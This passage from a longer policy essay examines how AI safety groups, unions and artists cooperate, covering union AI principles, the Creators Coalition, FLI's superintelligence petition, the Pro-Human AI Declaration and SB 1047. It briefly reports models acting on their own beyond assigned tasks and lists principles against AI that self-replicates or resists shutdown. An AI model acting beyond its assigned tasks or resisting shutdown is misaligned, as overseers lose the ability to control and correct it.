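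Cooperation is easiest when the goal is to stop something. Leicht notes in *Seductive Salience*, written in spring 2026, that opponents of the ban on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people who feared human extinction and appeared on Steve Bannon's show. They only had to dislike the ban, and they had little to agree on once the question became what Congress should do instead. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made the same point in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

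Groups can also endorse the same bill while backing opposing candidates, a conflict that would strain a permanent alliance. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes such a conflict in a 2026 congressional primary in North Carolina. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed her opponent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

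The article also quotes Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI and attended a British protest that PauseAI organized with a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug. He disliked the "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and didn't want to lend it support, though he thinks groups should be able to ally where their interests overlap. Signing a joint letter about one bill would commit him to less than attending a joint rally, because he could read the whole letter first.

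The approach has drawbacks. Partners must negotiate again for every bill, and a union that helped with the last one has no obligation to help with the next. The measures that suit it best, such as whistleblower protection, also tend to be modest. An international pause would need years of pressure from people who stay even when they get nothing else in return, which is an argument for McCoy's kind of coalition.

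### A test for joining a bill

Barnett's and Leicht's objections can be turned into questions for a safety group to ask before it endorses a bill:

1. Does at least one provision reduce catastrophic risk by itself?
2. Do the other provisions slow dangerous work at least as much as they slow safety work?
3. Can legislators revise the law if it turns out badly?
4. Would passing it leave room for a stronger safety law?
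5. Has the group told its partners which amendment would make it withdraw?

Asking the first question keeps a group on its own subject. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and control of compute, which safety advocates can't avoid, from "hobby" politics, which damages their credibility and gains them nothing.

A state ban on data centers could fail the first and fourth questions. Andy Masley, who writes about data centers and worries about advanced AI, argued in 2026 that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen sites, so most local bans would make AI slower and more expensive for users but have little effect on training. He cites Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley also fears that politicians who back a ban will get credit for dealing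 with AI, which would make a later bill on frontier models look unnecessary.

In a hypothetical example, an actors' union drafts a state bill with three parts. Part A requires a performer's consent before a company sells a digital replica of them. Part B protects employees who report serious dangers at any company that develops or uses AI. Part C forbids training AI on copyrighted work without a license, and has no end date.

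Part B passes the first question because it covers staff at frontier developers, who may see a danger before outsiders do. Part A has little bearing on catastrophe either way, so it is no reason to stay away. Part C is the difficult one because its effect on frontier AI is disputed and it would be hard to undo. The safety group could ask for an exemption for alignment research, which would address Barnett's main worry, and for a compulsory review after three years. To guard against the problem Masley raises, it could say publicly that the bill doesn't replace safety testing and name a testing bill it also supports.

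If the union accepts both amendments, the safety group should join and say at the start that it will withdraw its endorsement if the committee removes Part B. If it had to withdraw, the union could carry on with Parts A and C, and the safety group would have lost one bill rather than control of a movement.

Leicht's problem of size remains, though. A threat to withdraw won't save Part B if the group brings no votes and the union can pass the rest of the bill without the group's help. The group would need to offer something else the union wants, such as technical witnesses, help with drafting or support for the union's next bill.

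## How unions and creators see AI safety groups

Union leaders and artists rarely mention AI safety groups by name, talking instead about AI companies, employers and politicians. When they say "AI safety", they often mean protections that have little to do with catastrophe. Their published demands and their complaints about talk of human extinction are the best guide to how welcome a safety group would be.

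### The Workers First Initiative

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI on October 15, 2025. It combines a set of principles with a program to educate and mobilize members, and it supports a task force that lobbies for state and local laws. The AFL-CIO has eight priorities:

1. Stronger labor rights, with bargaining over new technology
2. Limits on harmful uses at work, such as surveillance that alerts managers when someone says "union"
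3. Copyright and likeness protection, including consent and pay for training
4. Job training that unions and employers run together
5. A role for workers in AI research, especially when taxpayers fund it
6. Transparency, and legal liability for systems that cause harm
7. High standards for the AI that public agencies buy
8. Protection of civil rights, and of elections from deepfakes

Safety advocates could support much of what the federation wants. It calls for testing AI systems before and during use, protecting workers who report misuse, and letting workers override an AI system's decision, without retaliation, when lives are at stake.

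But the principles don't mention extinction, superintelligence or frontier models, and the tests they call for would mostly examine AI as employers use it. A hospital testing a triage tool, for example, might find that the tool misjudges some patients' conditions. That test wouldn't show whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen, and it might come too late if the model is dangerous before its developer releases it.

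Unions and AI safety advocates sometimes use the same words for different dangers, which hides some of this gap. In its launch announcement, the AFL-CIO called for "strong, worker-centered AI safety", and Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, said unregulated AI was "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". In 2026, she and other labor leaders held a press conference in Sacramento about AI's "existential risks" to workers. AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* lists the dangers they had in mind: lost or worse jobs, and threats to workplace safety, privacy and civil rights.

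By June 2026 the federation had become more hostile to the industry. *Resolution 7* (2026), which the AFL-CIO's convention passed, accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of promoting "false, utopian visions" based on technologies that are "often fundamentally flawed". Many safety advocates worry about nearly the opposite, that the technology will work too well. Both views can be true, since a model might be bad at scheduling hotel cleaners and good at breaking into computers. But a union member who thinks AI is mostly a badly made product may not be receptive to a talk on superintelligence.

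The resolution does commit the federation to work with "civil society" and "philanthropy". It also demands that workers help decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. "Whether" could include refusing to build an AI system, although the rest of the text is about jobs, public services and the workplace.

### Bargaining as a way to regulate

Some union leaders think collective bargaining already gives them a better tool than legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, telling an AFL-CIO summit in March that bargaining had proved "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI.

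His argument is plausible for performers. SAG-AFTRA members ratified their first rules on digital replicas in December 2023, and California wrote a similar test into AB 2602 the following year. The union also got a concession from a developer without a new law. Mills Rodrigo reported in October 2025 that the union had reached a deal with Sora, OpenAI's video app, to crack down on videos that used actors' likenesses.

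Legislation has often disappointed unions. In 2025 California's labor federation got a bill through both houses that would have stopped AI "robot-bosses" from firing people without human oversight, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO told Axios that his later executive order on AI "says the right things, but it's just more research."

One limit of collective bargaining is that about nine in ten American workers have no union. Bargaining is also slower than Crabtree-Ireland's remark suggests, because the actors' 2023 contract ran until June 2026, and AI changed greatly in that time. Bargaining also depends on law. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which the Economic Policy Institute published with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others in November 2026, credits unions with winning limits on surveillance and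 protections against displacement. It then calls for Congress to pass bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and bargain.

Collective bargaining can do little about catastrophic risk unless AI developers' own staff organize. A studio can agree not to reuse its actors' scans, but it has no control over whether an AI developer tests a model's ability to help someone make bioweapons. A safety group that wants a union's support for legislation on frontier AI may therefore need to explain why this problem, unlike most of the union's problems with AI, can't be solved in a contract.

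### Differences among unions

Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, said of the split among unions over AI, "One loses, the other might gain." *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centers. Their members have few other places to find work. Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, in Northern Virginia, has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

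The disagreement became public that summer. Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, argued in the New York Times that people who want to keep streaming films and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that labor must unite against building them because of the technology they enable. Turner's position is closer to that of safety advocates who want a slowdown, though concern for his members' office jobs would be enough to explain it.

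The Teamsters' campaign against driverless trucks, led by their president, Sean O'Brien, also targets robotaxis. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, and Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, both talk about safety in terms of crashes. Finn told Bomey that the "value proposition" of a robotaxi is to get rid of the driver, at the public's expense. Urmson replies that trucking is "a very dangerous job".

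Unions of service and public workers worry about AI that may not work very well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), from AFSCME, which represents state and local government employees, accuses officials of treating the mere availability of AI tools "as an excuse" to eliminate jobs and reduce services. A clerk can lose her job this way even if the software can't do it. UNITE HERE, the hotel and restaurant workers' union, told the Senate in 2025 that racial and gender bias in AI could lead to discriminatory hiring. Stricter tests of frontier models for catastrophic risk would not address either complaint.

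Teachers have changed their position the most. The AFT began its training partnership with AI companies in the summer of 2025, and members objected within weeks. DeAngelis (2025) and another New York City chapter leader complained in *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* that the union had launched its AI academy with little input from ordinary members. DeAngelis hand-delivered the letter to Weingarten with a copy of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI.

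In May 2026 Weingarten called for schools to restrict AI tools aimed at students. Sparks (2026) contrasts this with the previous summer, when the union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies. "All this tech has been a huge experiment on kids," Weingarten said. She had therefore turned against much classroom AI, for reasons unrelated to extinction, some months before she called for a pause on frontier systems.

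Leaders and members of other unions have similar arguments. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes rank-and-file workers pushing back against leaders who embrace the technology. A union president's decision to sign on with a safety group, or to refuse, may therefore not reflect the members' views.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

In December 2025, 18 film, television and media professionals founded the Creators Coalition on AI. The founders included the director Daniel Kwan and the producer Jonathan Wang, who made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne. More than 500 people, from stars to crew members, signed at the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI*. Gordon-Levitt spoke of "many thousands" a month later.

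The coalition has four priorities: consent and pay for creative work and data, protection of jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and human authorship. It doesn't oppose AI as such. Its website contrasts people who want to adopt AI fast with "those who want to do this right". That distinction could put safety advocates and creators on the same side. Kwan hopes teachers, truck drivers and doctors will push back at the same time as filmmakers. He has gathered leaders of the Hollywood unions, including the Teamsters, in one room.

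Creators criticized the coalition for several reasons, and in January 2026 Kwan and Gordon-Levitt recorded a conversation to answer them. HITRECORD's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community* is the transcript. Some artists asked why the coalition didn't demand a ban on generative AI. Kwan, who says he barely wants to use the technology himself, thought asking for one would "get you laughed out of the rooms" where people make decisions. He also believes that banning a technology never works and drives its use underground.

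He was talking about tools that anyone can already use, so his objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built. But a safety group that asked him to campaign for one would need to explain the difference.

Kwan wants to slow down, but Gordon-Levitt disagreed. He said he usually bristles at that idea because it lets venture capitalists present the choice as one between progress and standing still. He said "we should go fast" and steer towards better uses. By September 2026 he was harsher about AI companies. In *The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down*, Dodds (2026) reports him saying that the law should close them because of how they operate. That is compatible with his earlier view if he objects to how they do business and not to the pace of the technology.

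Other critics asked whether famous people were just protecting themselves, and why the founders' list included people with AI companies. Kwan defended two colleagues whose small company trains its models entirely on licensed material, although this sacrifices some speed and perhaps quality. He and Gordon-Levitt were less sure how to answer a question about money. Studios own the copyright in most of Kwan's films, so any payment for training on them would go to the studios, and the costume designer and camera crew might get nothing.

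Kwan expects executives to settle the copyright question whether or not his coalition exists, because it affects their profits. He fears that everyone will then declare AI ethical, and that the pressure for job protection and rules on deepfakes will fade. Disney had already changed sides. A few months after Hollywood studios protested against Sora's use of their characters, Disney agreed to license its own to the app as part of a $1 billion investment deal with OpenAI. A safety group that recruited creators through copyright could lose part of its coalition in the same way.

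Other groups like the coalition have different priorities. Kathleen Kennedy, the former president of Lucasfilm, convened private talks among filmmakers, studio executives and technology people, who published a framework in favor of human-controlled AI in August 2026. *Hollywood's Secret AI Talks Go Public* (Rushfield, 2026) gives an insider's account. In Britain, publishers, musicians, photographers and unions formed the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. Its three principles, summarized in STM's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition*, call for a licensing market with strong copyright, control and transparency for creators, and growth in both the creative and technology industries. The British coalition is unlikely to support a pause in AI development, because it wants the AI industry to grow and pay creators for their work.

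### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint safety advocates hear most often is that warnings about extinction take attention away from people AI is hurting now and flatter AI companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world.

Critics were making both points by the spring of 2023. That March, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded in a public statement that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. They pointed instead to exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power, which are similar to the complaints of unions and artists. The journalist Brian Merchant made the point about flattery in a Los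 Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*.

Merchant's newsletter, Blood in the Machine, was later part of a coalition that issued a joint statement in 2025. The coalition also included the AFT and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The AI Now Institute published the statement, which opposed "Big Tech special interests" writing the rules for AI and the economy.

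The complaint returned in September 2026, when several current and recently departed Anthropic employees warned publicly about extinction from AI. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that blindly believing such warnings means missing risks like economic and social destabilization. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Both are technology journalists, but the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt made a similar argument in October. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt warns the real AI threat isn't killer robots*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he sees the companies as the real threat.

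Labor could support the first part of the complaint with an example from California. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, whose definition of catastrophe leaves out lost jobs, and vetoed the bill against robot bosses. A union leader might reasonably conclude that politicians find it easier to regulate a hypothetical disaster than an employer. But that doesn't show that signing SB 53 led Newsom to veto the labor bill. He had vetoed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, so he may dislike any rules that businesses find expensive.

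Safety advocates reply that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and the AFT's example supports their case. It joined the 2025 statement, and its president has since called for a pause on frontier systems without dropping her complaints about jobs or children. Researchers have also tested the distraction claim in survey experiments. Both camps feel neglected. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that two former Anthropic researchers went public because they thought existential threats were getting too little attention.

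The charge of flattery is less convincing against campaigners than against executives. Jacob Coxon, one of those who resigned from Anthropic, said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to promote his former employer. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who wants Hollywood to adopt the technology, thinks alarming talk puts customers off. In *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, written after a panel with Kwan and Wang at the Sundance Film Festival, he complained that some AI leaders describe AI as an unstoppable force that may "wipe out many jobs", which hasn't encouraged filmmakers to use it.

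Ng's example also shows that extinction warnings aren't the only claims that make AI sound powerful. Predictions of mass unemployment do too, and unions repeat them. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) notes that the AFL-CIO, when it launched Workers First, warned of job losses that AI leaders had predicted. If a union may quote an executive's forecast about jobs to demand protection, a safety advocate may do the same with a forecast about extinction.

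The part of the complaint that holds up is about priorities. If campaigners talk only about extinction, an illustrator with no commissions or a clerk whose office has closed has no reason to think they care about her problem.

### Why some take catastrophe seriously

Some union leaders and artists now worry about more than AI's present harms, for varying reasons. Weingarten was already concerned in 2023, when she said in an AFT statement after attending a Senate forum on AI that the technology raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind". Between that statement and her September 2026 warning about rogue AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks, according to Veiga.

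Weingarten also makes an argument that doesn't depend on an AI agent going rogue. In *The Race Around AI*, she asks whether people will direct AI or whether humanity will "take a back seat" to what chatbots and algorithms decide. The question extends an old union concern, who is in charge at work, to society as a whole.

Gordon-Levitt's concern about property leads him to warn of something like a catastrophe. He says AI companies openly intend to do nearly all economically valuable work, using material they took from everyone else without paying. If they succeed, he expects a few "kings" to own everything while the rest of the population live as serfs, which he calls totalitarianism. This could happen even if AI systems never disobeyed anyone. Safety advocates who worry about concentrated power would recognize the danger, but they usually want to restrict the most capable models, while he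 wants to make companies pay for data.

Kwan is closer to the safety movement. He spent three years talking to people in the field and produced the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. He thinks companies and countries are caught in an arms race that pushes them to release systems as fast as possible, and he wants people everywhere to press their leaders for global coordination. Gordon-Levitt told him that the geopolitical race was "a bit of sleight of hand", an excuse for businesses to make money and gather power. Gordon-Levitt's view implies that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for China, while Kwan's implies that creators who want to stop the race will need a treaty, because copyright settlements and union contracts can't stop it.

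## Artists and unions as signatories of statements on extinction and superintelligence

Very few artists signed the two famous warnings of 2023. In October 2025, Kwan and Gordon-Levitt both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, although they disagree about the race with China. Unions followed in March 2026, endorsing a text that omits most of their usual demands.

### The two statements of 2023

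*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, had parts that could have appealed to a union. It included the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" It also called for watermarks on synthetic content and for institutions to cope with economic disruption.

The letter's first signatories came mostly from universities and technology companies. An unofficial copy of the list on a blog, careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), has no performer or union officer among its first 200 names. The best-known author among them is the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Craig Peters, who ran the photo agency Getty Images, signed, and so did Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which Getty was then suing for training an image generator on Getty's photographs. The letter makes no demand about copying,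 so both men could sign it without changing their positions in the lawsuit.

No pause followed. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, went on to start an AI laboratory of his own, as Dawn notes.

In May 2023, four weeks into the Hollywood writers' strike, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The center sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes the musician Grimes, the actor and director Ramy Youssef, and a Cornell professor of labor relations, but the prominent names include no union leader. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, academics and businesspeople made up most of the list.

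The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were near the top of the list of signatories to the statement on extinction. A striking screenwriter who signed would have joined them in supporting a statement that contained no specific demands of their companies. That may have discouraged some creators from signing, though the organizers may not have asked many.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

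The petition that FLI launched on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) had more famous signatories. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* lists Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, will.i.am, Kwan and Gordon-Levitt, along with Grimes, who had also signed in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the extinction statement but not this petition, though FLI quoted them on the petition's website as evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

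Anthony Aguirre of FLI told TIME he thought the only thing likely to stop the AI companies was a "widespread realization among society at all its levels" that people don't want superintelligence. That is a reason to seek signatures from outside the field. Computer scientists can testify that a technology is dangerous, but their signatures alone would show little about what the rest of society wants.

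The performers' objections differed. Fry's reason was close to FLI's. Hardin quotes him saying that superintelligence would produce "a power that we could neither understand nor control", and that nobody needs it to get the benefits of AI.

Gordon-Levitt wanted AI tools that cure diseases or help with national security, and asked in a video, "Why does it have to all be one big product that does everything?" He answered that such a product would make more money. He said companies that talk about superintelligence mean to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising, which describes chatbots that already existed rather than superintelligence.

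The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first among the concerns in its preamble and extinction last. An actor who worries mainly about losing work can sign it without expecting human extinction. Legislators therefore can't infer how many signatories fear extinction from the number of signatures, which FLI put at more than 134,000 in 2026. One count of 71,390 signatures also included 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected on its own copy of the petition.

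FLI's announcement named a retired admiral, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and a duke and duchess, but no union leader.

### The meeting in New Orleans

FLI involved unions through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a meeting of about 90 people at a New Orleans Marriott in January 2026. The attendees, who hadn't known who else would be there, included labor representatives, church leaders, conservative academics and organizers who had once drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. Max Tegmark of FLI had invited participants after a trial meeting in Manhattan, and the guest list is still private.

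FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen companies' interests dominate other conferences because of their size and money. The decision was a change for FLI, whose 2017 conference at Asilomar in California drew more than 100 technology figures. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the 23 principles that came out of that conference.

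The New Orleans group approved 33 principles, and the least popular had the support of 94 percent of attendees, or about 85 of 90 people. Joe Allen of Humans First, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, was surprised at how quickly people agreed, for example, that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment to it. Such high support is impressive in a group with such different politics, but it is weaker evidence of agreement about AI in general, because the organizers chose the guests and proposals that divided them could have been dropped before the final text.

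*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a principle headed "No Superintelligence Race", which matters most to safety advocates. It states that the development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". The wording is almost identical to that of the October petition. Other principles would forbid AI systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, and would require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control.

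SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed the Declaration as organizations. So did the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association, whose members work in a trade that synthetic voices directly threaten. (Nguyen also lists a "Screen Writers Guild", but no writers' guild appears among the endorsers, so she may have meant SAG-AFTRA.)

### What the Declaration leaves out

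The preamble opens with people "replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". A novelist or illustrator who read that far might expect a principle on copyright. There isn't one. There is nothing on collective bargaining either, and, more surprisingly given who signed, nothing on digital replicas. For each of these demands, the Declaration has a principle that comes close:

| Demand | Nearest principle | What it would leave out |
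|---|---|---|
| Consent and pay for training | People may access, correct and delete their personal data, including from training sets | Permission beforehand, payment, and works such as novels that aren't personal data |
| Control of digital replicas | Companies must label AI content that people could mistake for human work | A labeled copy of an actor could still replace the actor |
| Collective bargaining | Decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support | Any duty on an employer to negotiate |
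| Human review of firing and discipline | Humans should be able to understand and override AI systems | A worker's right to appeal, since the human could be the manager |

The right to delete data from training sets is the most useful of these to creators. A voice actor could argue that recordings of her voice are personal data and ask a company to remove them. But she would have to find out that the company had them, and the company could keep whatever it had already earned from the model.

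Safety advocates, by contrast, got their central demand in full. The bargain looks lopsided, and there are a few possible explanations.

One possible reason for leaving out labor and copyright clauses is that they would have put off some signatories. The individual endorsers include Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies for training on licensed work; Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons, who has campaigned for decades against overly strict copyright; and Peter Suber, who advises Harvard on open access to research. These three seem unlikely to agree on a strong principle on training consent. Collective bargaining could have caused similar trouble with some of the conservatives. This is a guess, because the meeting was confidential and outsiders can't tell whether such clauses were proposed and rejected.

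Another possibility is that unions didn't give up much by signing. In the version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that carries the date of the New Orleans meeting, signatories agree only "with the spirit of the following principles". Endorsers could also attach comments. Project Liberty Institute, for example, praised the Declaration's vision but wrote that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. A union that signs on these terms can keep demanding bargaining rights and copyright protection elsewhere, as the AFL-CIO did at its convention three months later.

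There is some evidence that safety groups support labor statements in return. FLI and the youth-led safety group Encode joined the AFL-CIO and the AFT in signing a letter to Congress about workers, which the Economic Policy Institute published. If the groups support one another's texts, omissions from any one text matter less.

The omissions still matter when a legislator uses the Declaration as a guide to what the whole coalition wants. A bill could follow all 33 principles and still give illustrators no say over AI training and warehouse workers no say over scheduling software. Gordon-Levitt signed both the October petition and the Declaration, but neither includes the principle that people should own their digital work. Fortune reported that he told a conference in December 2025 that AI is heading down a "pretty dystopian road" without that principle.

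Agreement required vagueness about money and power at work. People from Bannon to the Progressive Democrats of America could agree that prosperity should be "shared broadly" because the phrase doesn't specify who pays whom. The superintelligence clause is much more specific, but it would place no immediate burden on anyone in the room, since nobody there was building superintelligence.

### Who a signature speaks for

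A celebrity's signature is the easiest to get and attracts the most attention. Bloomberg's headline put Prince Harry ahead of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. But a celebrity's signature commits only the celebrity. Stephen Fry and Kate Bush can't deliver union members' votes or call a strike, and signing doesn't oblige them to do anything further.

A union officer can do more, because the office comes with staff, access to politicians and a public platform. Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, endorsed the Declaration, as did at least six members of the union's national or local boards. AFT president Randi Weingarten also signed. She missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text after months of conversations with Tegmark. "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it," she told Nguyen, comparing FLI's outlook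 with her union's guidelines for AI in schools.

Her main reason was leverage. The AFT could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but she thought they would be more nervous if it came with other unions, religious organizations and some allies from the other party, which she called a "key demanding coalition". Her explanation did not depend on believing that superintelligence was near. Alex McCoy makes much the same argument from the AI safety side.

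When a union signs as an organization, its endorsement can outlast the president who arranged it. The union can also support candidates through its political committees, which FLI, as a charity, is not allowed to do. A union's signature is the most valuable of the three to a safety group, if the union acts on it.

The AFT's later record is mixed. Two months after the Declaration came out, Weingarten refused to back the data center moratorium, which shows that a union can endorse a ban on superintelligence and still reject the most readily available bill to slow AI down. In December she called for a pause on frontier systems, as FLI would have hoped, but the Declaration may have had little to do with it, because alarming incidents and warnings from AI company staff came in between. The Declaration does complicate the story of a sudden conversion that autumn, because Weingarten had already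 accepted a conditional ban on superintelligence in March.

FLI at first told Nguyen that the AFL-CIO had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, and her article now carries a correction. The AFL-CIO answers to its member unions, including the electricians' union, which was campaigning to keep data center construction going. The institute's endorsement is worth having, but it doesn't show that a body answerable to those unions had accepted a ban on superintelligence, as the federation's endorsement would have.

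Union members may not have had a say in whether their union signed. Unions normally put contracts to a vote of their members, as SAG-AFTRA did in 2026, but they can sign a declaration without one.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Artists and union leaders are much harder to find among the signatories of the next prominent statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that improves itself and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

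The first 21 names on the statement's website include no performer, visual artist or union officer. Several of them, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, write popular books, but they aren't listed as representatives of authors. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the coalition as scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. Anyone can sign, so someone less prominent from the arts may have done so since.

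The coalition also includes people from the AI industry. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, singles out the signatories Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who leads a movement to develop AI faster. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed. FLI had invited labor and kept the industry out in New Orleans, but here people from the industry signed alongside Tegmark, and no labor representatives appeared at the front of the list.

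The statement's subject probably explains much of why the unions did not sign. It accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy about safety and does not mention copied books, lost jobs or surveillance at work. A union might also hesitate to single out one company when it has to deal with several, and the AFT takes money from Anthropic for its teacher training. But none of the unions has publicly given a reason, and they may not have been invited to sign.

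### Whether famous signatories change anything

No published study appears to have tested whether a celebrity's signature changes anyone's opinion about superintelligence. FLI's own polls don't measure this, because FLI released them along with its statements and didn't compare people who had heard about the signatories with people who hadn't. The best evidence comes from research on other topics.

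In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (2013), the economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore studied Oprah Winfrey's support for Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primary. They measured her local influence by subscriptions to her magazine and sales of books she had recommended. Obama did better where her influence was greater, and they estimated that she brought him about a million extra votes. Her influence had no such connection with the results of earlier elections, which makes it less likely that her readers lived in places that already favored candidates like Obama.

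That is a large effect, but Winfrey was unusually trusted, and she asked her audience for something they could do within weeks. Followers of Fry or Gordon-Levitt cannot vote on superintelligence.

*When Celebrities Speak* (2019), by Vivi Alatas and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in Indonesia that was somewhat like a petition. Forty-six celebrities and organizations, with 7.8 million Twitter followers between them, let the researchers randomize when their accounts posted messages in favor of vaccination. Users were far more likely to like or share a message if they could see that a celebrity had written it. The evidence that the campaign changed beliefs was only suggestive. Messages that cited a source spread less than those that didn't, which is a difficulty for safety advocates who want artists to pass on scientists' findings.

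Famous supporters have had little visible success in influencing AI policy. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 despite a letter from Hollywood figures, and the following October Gordon-Levitt accused him of being "too scared" to sign another AI bill. These outcomes suggest that celebrities have less influence than the industry, at least in California, though two cases involving one governor don't prove that they have none.

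Opponents also object that performers don't know what they are talking about. At the Fortune conference, Stephen Messer of the AI company Collective[i] told Gordon-Levitt from the audience that his arguments were falling apart in a "room full of AI people". Messer claimed that privacy rules had ruined the American facial recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt conceded that the subject was complicated, but replied that opponents of regulation "often cherry-pick" bad laws to argue against having any. Earlier, a Meta spokesman had responded to his criticism of the company's chatbots by pointing out that his wife used to sit on OpenAI's board. That response questioned his motives but did not address whether the chatbots were safe for children.

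The complaint about expertise is fair for technical claims. Fry's word alone would be little reason to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. But Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are experts on the subject, signed the same petition. One of the petition's two conditions is public support, and a musician's opinion counts as much as an engineer's on whether the public wants superintelligence.

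The objection is stronger when a celebrity changes what a petition is about. Someone who signed because of Gordon-Levitt's video might expect a ban on superintelligence to remove chatbots that befriend children and fill the internet with slop. The ban would leave those products on the market, and a parent who learned this later might well feel misled by the actor and FLI.

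## Bills and letters they have backed together or apart

A bill tests an alliance more than a statement does, because a bill can become law and have consequences. The first such test was California's SB 1047 in 2024.

### SB 1047

The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a disaster before releasing it, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. They could also have been liable if a model caused serious harm.

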